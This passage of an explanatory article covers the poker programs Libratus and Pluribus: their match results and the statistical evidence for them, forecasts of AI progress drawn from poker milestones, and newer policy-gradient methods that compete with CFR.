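Matches against Baby Tartanian8, the winner of the 2016 computer poker competition, show how much computation during play helped Libratus. The plain blueprint scored −8 ± 15 mbb/g, so it was no better than the older program. Removing unlikely actions from its later rounds brought the score to 18 ± 21. Libratus scored 59 ± 28 when it used nested subgame solving with only Baby Tartanian8's bet sizes, and the full version scored 63 ± 28. Nearly all of its advantage over the older program therefore came from subgame solving. Exact replies to unusual bets probably mattered more against humans, who could look for gaps between the bet sizes.

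In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four heads-up specialists: Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou. Each was guaranteed $20,000, and they split another $120,000 according to how much better each did than the worst performer. Libratus won 147 mbb/g, or $14.70 a hand with a big blind of $100, and finished ahead of all four. Brown and Sandholm give a p-value of 0.0002, which means a program with no real advantage would do this well about once in 5,000 such matches. The margin is much smaller than DeepStack's, but the match is better evidence of superhuman play because the opponents specialized in this game.

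### Pluribus

Two years later, Brown and Sandholm extended the approach to six players with Pluribus. Libratus always solved its subgames to the end of the hand, which takes far too long on the flop when several players remain. DeepStack's networks were also impractical, because training them required solving huge numbers of situations in advance, and each added player increases the computation needed.

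Pluribus also stops its search early, but it gives each remaining player a choice of four ways to continue the hand. One is the blueprint, and the others are versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. To make the folding version, Pluribus multiplies every folding probability by five, then rescales all the probabilities to total 100%. If the blueprint folds 20% of the time, calls 60% and raises 20%, this version folds 56%, calls 33% and raises 11%.

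These options prevent the mistake from the rock-paper-scissors example because the search now allows for opponents' reactions. If Pluribus bluffed too often, an opponent in the search could switch to the calling version and make the bluffs lose money, so the search favours balanced strategies. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, estimate that limiting the search depth this way cut the computing power and memory needed by a factor of at least 100,000.

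No theorem guarantees that Pluribus plays well, so the case for it rests on its results. With more than two players, CFR may not reach an equilibrium, and an equilibrium strategy could still lose. Pluribus also uses unsafe search, which has no guarantee even in two-player games. Brown and Sandholm chose it because it usually wins more in practice than safe search and runs about four times faster. To limit the risk, Pluribus starts each search from the beginning of the betting round and allows for opponents changing strategy at any point since then.

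Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two experiments. In one, five professionals at a time played with one copy of Pluribus for 10,000 hands over 12 days. They came from a pool of 13 who had each won over $1 million. Pluribus won 48 mbb/g after AIVAT, with a standard error of 25. In the other, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which won 32 mbb/g from them on average, with a standard error of 15. The copies could not collude, because Pluribus has no information about who its opponents are and does not adapt to them.

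The blueprint took eight days to compute on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core-hours, which Brown and Sandholm estimate would cost about $144. Libratus used about 15 million core-hours, over a thousand times as many.

| Program | Game | Opponents | Hands | Margin (mbb/g) | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack, 2016 | Heads-up no-limit | 33 professionals | 44,852 | 486 ± 40 (95% interval) | One graphics card during play |
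| Libratus, 2017 | Heads-up no-limit | 4 heads-up specialists | 120,000 | 147 (p = 0.0002) | Some 15 million core-hours; 100 processors during play |
| Pluribus, 2019 | Six-player no-limit | 5 professionals at a time | 10,000 | 48 (standard error 25) | 12,400 core-hours; 2 processors during play |
| Pluribus, 2019 | Six-player no-limit | 1 professional, with 5 copies of Pluribus | 10,000 | 32 (standard error 15) | Same |

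### How strong is the evidence for Pluribus?

Pluribus lost chips in the experiment with five humans. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) puts its result before AIVAT at −70 mbb/g, with a standard error of 88. *Playing the Player* (2025) calls the trial contentious because of this loss, and mistakenly describes AIVAT, which estimates actual winnings, as a measure of how closely Pluribus followed a perfect version of itself. The raw result is too imprecise to contradict the adjusted one, since its 95% interval runs from about −240 to +100.

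AIVAT can mislead if someone chooses its value estimates after seeing the results. Kim and Sandholm showed this by tuning the estimates on the Pluribus hands to "prove" that every player had won, and also that every player had lost. They know of no published match in which this happened and call the original results correct, though Sandholm helped make Pluribus. Outsiders cannot fully check the figure of 48, because the published hands do not include the probabilities with which Pluribus chose its actions. Adjusting for the cards alone leaves a standard error of about 85, which is too large to confirm that figure.

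The margin of 48 is also less than two standard errors from zero. Brown and Sandholm report a p-value of 0.028 from a one-tailed test, which tests only whether Pluribus was winning. The two-tailed test that Moravčík and colleagues used for DeepStack would give about 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The experiment with five copies gives somewhat stronger evidence, with a one-tailed p-value of 0.014. If Pluribus only broke even in both settings, the combined result would be this good about one time in 500. Pluribus was therefore probably better than these professionals, but its advantage could be anywhere from very small to very large.

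Another objection in *Playing the Player* is that the humans had none of their own money at risk. Their pay did depend on their results. In the five-human experiment, it ranged from $0.40 to $1.60 a hand, rising five cents for each extra 10 mbb/g. It is unknown whether they would have played better for their own money. They also had only 12 days to look for weaknesses in a program whose search isn't guaranteed to be free of them, so the experiment is weak evidence of how Pluribus would do against opponents who had studied it for months.

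## What did poker show about forecasts of AI progress?

In 1997, Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer could solve poker games with 140,000 nodes. They wrote of solving full-scale poker that "it is unlikely that we will ever be able to do so". Bowling and colleagues quote the line in their paper on Cepheus, the program that essentially solved limit hold'em 17 years later.

The forecast was reasonable for the methods of the time. Limit hold'em has about seven trillion times as many nodes as the games Koller and Pfeffer could solve. With computers doubling in power every two years, closing that gap would have taken about 85 years, even if the computation needed had grown only in proportion to the size of the game. Researchers closed it in 17 years because they found algorithms that needed far less time and memory, and ran them on 200 computers at once.

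The forecast is also hard to score because "full-scale poker" could mean different games. Two-player limit hold'em is the smallest version of poker that people play competitively, and none of the programs that beat professionals at no-limit hold'em solved no-limit. If the phrase means no-limit, Koller and Pfeffer could still turn out to be right.

### The odds against Libratus

Bookmakers expected Libratus to lose its match in January 2017. *Poker Play Begins in "Brains Vs. AI"* (Spice, 2017), a Carnegie Mellon University announcement, cites Sandholm for odds of between 4-to-1 and 5-to-1 against the program. At 4-to-1, a $1 bet on Libratus wins $4, so the bettor breaks even if Libratus wins one time in five. The odds imply a 17–20% chance of Libratus winning, or slightly less after allowing for the bookmakers' profit margin.

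Libratus won easily, but that doesn't show that the odds were wrong, since an event with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. Suppose one forecaster had given Libratus a 20% chance and another 80%. Someone who trusted them equally beforehand should now think the second is four times as likely to be the better forecaster. That is some evidence, but it would take many such matches to show that bookmakers underestimate AI in general.

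The bookmakers also had little evidence on which to base their odds. Libratus's predecessor, Claudico, had lost to professionals in 2015, and Libratus went on to do 238 mbb/g better. DeepStack had won a month before the match, but its opponents were not heads-up specialists.

### The World Series of Poker milestone

In May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked machine learning researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). One was "Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker." The 37 researchers who received this question gave it, on aggregate, a 50% chance of being feasible within 3.6 years, or by early 2020. A milestone was "feasible" if one of the best-resourced labs could achieve it in less than a year if it chose to. Brown and Sandholm published Pluribus in July 2019, about six months before the forecast date.

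The forecast looks less precise when the same answers are summarized in a different way. Grace and colleagues averaged the respondents' probabilities for each year. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) instead fitted a curve to each person's answers and took the median of the curves' parameters, which moved the poker date to mid-2021. The choice of method can make a much larger difference, as it does for beating professional game testers at all Atari games, where the first method gives 2025 and the second gives late 2033.

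Whether Pluribus met the milestone depends on how literally one reads it. Zhang and colleagues count it as met, as did all three judges who graded the milestones for Alexander in *Through a Glass Darkly*. But the World Series main event is a tournament with thousands of entrants, in which prizes depend on finishing order. A player close to a bigger prize may be right to turn down a bet that would win chips on average, because losing would end their tournament. Pluribus played in six-player games where everyone started each hand with the same number of chips, so its results don't show how well it would handle these decisions. On the other hand, amateurs have won the main event, so a much weaker program could also win it with some luck. Pluribus seems to have reached the level of play the question was about, but a respondent who took the wording literally could reasonably disagree.

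AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) collected 738 responses between June and August 2022. Alexander reports that the median date for the poker milestone was now 2027, although by the judges' reading Pluribus had already reached it three years before the survey.

Some respondents may have had a real tournament in mind, and others may have assumed that a survey would not ask about something AI had already done. Alexander tests the second explanation with five other milestones, which the judges thought ChatGPT met about three months after the survey closed. The researchers answered before these milestones were met, yet their median forecasts were between four and ten years. Alexander suggests that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for a task of that difficulty, whatever the current date. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for the median milestone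 moved three years later, half as far as it would have moved if respondents had given the same number of years both times.

If this is right, the accuracy of the 2016 poker forecast was partly luck. Respondents thought poker was a fairly easy task, predicted it would take three or four years, and happened to be asked at the right time. Their forecasts for the milestones were also reasonable as a group. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the 2016 forecasts implied about four milestones would be met by the start of 2022, with a 95% interval of one to seven, and found that two had been.

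Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, kept the poker question unchanged in their 2023 survey. They repeated all of the 2016 tasks, including any they thought AI had already achieved. This makes the surveys easier to compare, but respondents have to guess what would count as success.

### Extrapolating the size of solved games

Another way to forecast is to extend a trend. Nobody seems to have published the following forecast in 2012. It is a simple calculation made in hindsight, using the sizes of the games that researchers had solved:

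| Year | Game | Method | Information sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Rhode Island hold'em, a research game | Linear programming | 3.94×10^6 |
| 2007 | Abstraction of limit hold'em | CFR | 5.7×10^7 |
| 2012 | Larger abstraction of limit hold'em | CFR | 3.8×10^10 |
| 2014 | Limit hold'em, with equivalent suits merged | CFR+ | 1.38×10^13 |

From 2007 to 2012, the size grew by a factor of 667, or about 3.7-fold a year. Starting in 2005 gives almost the same rate. Limit hold'em is 363 times larger than the 2012 game, so at this rate reaching that size would take another four and a half years, until 2016 or 2017. The trend's prediction was therefore about two years late, which is good for such a crude method and much better than "unlikely ever".

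The same trend puts no-limit hold'em, with its 10^161 information sets, about 260 years after limit hold'em. Yet DeepStack and Libratus beat professionals within two years of Cepheus's announcement.

Part of the problem is the counting method. The limit figure merges hands that differ only in their suits, while the no-limit figure does not, but correcting for this would change the forecast by only a few years. The number of possible bets matters far more. Smaller blinds and stacks cut the count to about 10^48 with little effect on strategy, and the trend would reach that game in about 60 years instead of 260. The count is a poor measure of difficulty because it depends so much on the size of the chips.

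The more basic mistake would be to use this trend to predict matches at all, because a program can beat people without solving the game. Polaris beat professionals at limit hold'em more than six years before Cepheus essentially solved it. Forecasters would have done better to track results against professionals, but before 2016 the only major no-limit match was Claudico's.

### Algorithms, computation and search

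Faster computers explain only part of this progress. The 2007 CFR program trained for about 1,300 processor-hours. Pluribus's blueprint took only about nine times as many in 2019, although on faster cores. A well-funded lab could have afforded that much computation years earlier, but it would have lacked a practical way to search ahead in a game with hidden cards and several players.

Computation mattered more for Cepheus and Libratus, which used far more of it, though Cepheus also depended on CFR+ and on data compression.

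AI researchers tend to give hardware more credit for progress in AI generally. AI Impacts asked them how much less progress there would have been if the cost of computing had fallen 5-fold instead of 20-fold over a given period. The median answer was 60% less. It was 50% less for half as much progress in algorithms over the past decade, and 25% less for half as much research effort. In the 2023 survey, respondents again thought cheaper computing had mattered most, and algorithms and research effort least. Poker is a single case and may be unusual, but a forecast based on hardware trends alone would have put these results much later.

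Libratus was stronger than earlier programs because it searched during play. Its blueprint alone was no better than the previous champion. Noam Brown later joined OpenAI and worked on reasoning models, which are language models that use extra computation to work through a problem before they answer. In a 2024 talk, Brown said that letting a poker program search for 20 seconds a hand had helped as much as making its model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. He argued that language models could improve in a similar way, so developers would not have to rely only on training larger ones.

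The comparison is limited, partly because a poker program knows the rules exactly and can calculate what each player wins at the end of any hand. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes reliance on accurate simulators as one of the main limits on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Mathematics and programming are fairly close to poker in this respect, because a computer can check a proof or run a test. Telling whether extra thinking has improved a business plan is much harder. Reasoning models also do not solve subgames as Libratus did, so the figure of 100,000 is weak evidence of how much they should gain.

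Results from Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces, support both sides. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presented DeepNash, which reached the level of human experts without search. Its makers avoided search because hidden pieces can be arranged in too many ways. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), DeepNash ranked third among the expert players on the Gravon games platform. Expert play therefore did not require search, but in 2025 Samuel Sokota and colleagues reached a superhuman level by combining self-play with search during play.

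### Promised applications

The builders of poker programs also forecast how their methods would be used. Before the Libratus match, Sandholm named business negotiations, military strategy, cybersecurity and medical treatment as applications. Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, thought people might one day have their phones negotiate the price of a new car. Interviewed for *In Latest Man Vs. Machine Battle, the Machine is Winning* (Darrow, 2017), Moore gave the example of an assistant that bargains with Uber and Lyft without revealing how much its owner would pay.

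There is much less evidence of practical use than these forecasts suggested. Bowling and colleagues mention deployed game-theory systems that schedule airport checkpoints, air marshals and coast guard patrols, but they do not say that these systems use CFR. For CFR itself, they cite research on making decisions that hold up under uncertainty, with only a potential application to medicine. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) lists research that applies algorithms for imperfect-information games to network security, aerial combat, self-driving vehicles and other areas. One of these studies applies CFR to radar that has to avoid jamming, but several others use different methods.

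The military forecast has the best support. Sandholm founded Strategy Robot, which won a Pentagon contract worth up to $10 million in 2018. The contract shows that the military was interested, but not that the methods worked in practice. The clearest commercial use of CFR is still in poker, where players study with programs that compute near-equilibrium strategies.

The methods are hard to transfer to other problems, such as negotiation. A car buyer and a dealer can both gain from a sale, so an equilibrium strategy lacks the guarantee it has in two-player poker. Before CFR can start, someone also has to estimate how much the dealer values the car and what offers the dealer might make, and the quality of the strategy depends on those estimates.

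### Is CFR still necessary?

For years, most researchers thought that programs needed CFR or a similar method to learn games with hidden information. The simpler alternative, a policy gradient method, trains a neural network by making actions that led to good results more likely. In rock-paper-scissors, a simple version can keep cycling between strategies. If the opponent plays too much rock, the program shifts to paper, the opponent shifts to scissors, and so on.

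Rudolph and colleagues argue that two common adjustments largely solve this problem. One of the methods they tested, magnetic mirror descent, chooses the next strategy π to maximize

E[q(a)] − α · KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π, πₜ)

The first term is the average value of the actions under π. KL measures how much two strategies differ, so the second term penalizes moving away from a fixed reference strategy ρ, such as playing every action equally often. The third penalizes moving far from the current strategy πₜ. The numbers α and η control the strength of the penalties.

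Suppose the program currently plays rock, paper and scissors equally often, ρ does the same, α and η are both 1, and the opponent plays paper. Rock is then worth −1, paper 0 and scissors +1. The program next plays rock about 19% of the time, paper 31% and scissors 51%. Regret matching, from the same starting point with no earlier regrets, would switch to scissors completely. CFR smooths out such swings by averaging the strategy over many passes, but that average is awkward to compute when the strategy is a neural network.

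Rudolph and colleagues compared seven algorithms on five games: a version of Liar's Dice, and four versions of tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. The games have between 6 and 27 million information sets, few enough to calculate exploitability exactly. The researchers tried 50 settings of each algorithm on each game, then ran the best five settings ten more times, for 7,000 runs in total. Three general-purpose policy gradient methods performed best, about equally well. ESCHER, the only algorithm based on CFR, was not competitive on any game.

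This is strong evidence that policy gradient methods deserve more attention, but it doesn't show that they are better in general. None of the games was poker, and Rudolph and colleagues point out that four of them are similar and that they tested only one neural-network version of CFR. They also stopped every run after 10 million steps, although early tests suggested that all the algorithms would have kept improving.

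*A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gave the first proof that a policy gradient method playing against itself can approach an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games with imperfect information. The proof applies to a slightly modified game, and it guarantees only that the best strategy found during training comes close to equilibrium, not that the last one does.

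The simpler methods have since beaten top human players at another game with hidden information. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program for Generals.io, a real-time strategy game in which players see only part of the map. Lisý and Schmid had worked on DeepStack, but this time they used a plain policy gradient method that learned only from wins and losses. After seven days of training on four graphics cards, the program beat the two strongest human players, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18. It also came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public server.

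In some games with hidden information, superhuman play therefore no longer requires CFR. It remains the standard method for games small enough to store in a table, where it can get very close to equilibrium. Rudolph and colleagues used a variant of it to compute the near-equilibrium strategies that they matched against the neural networks.
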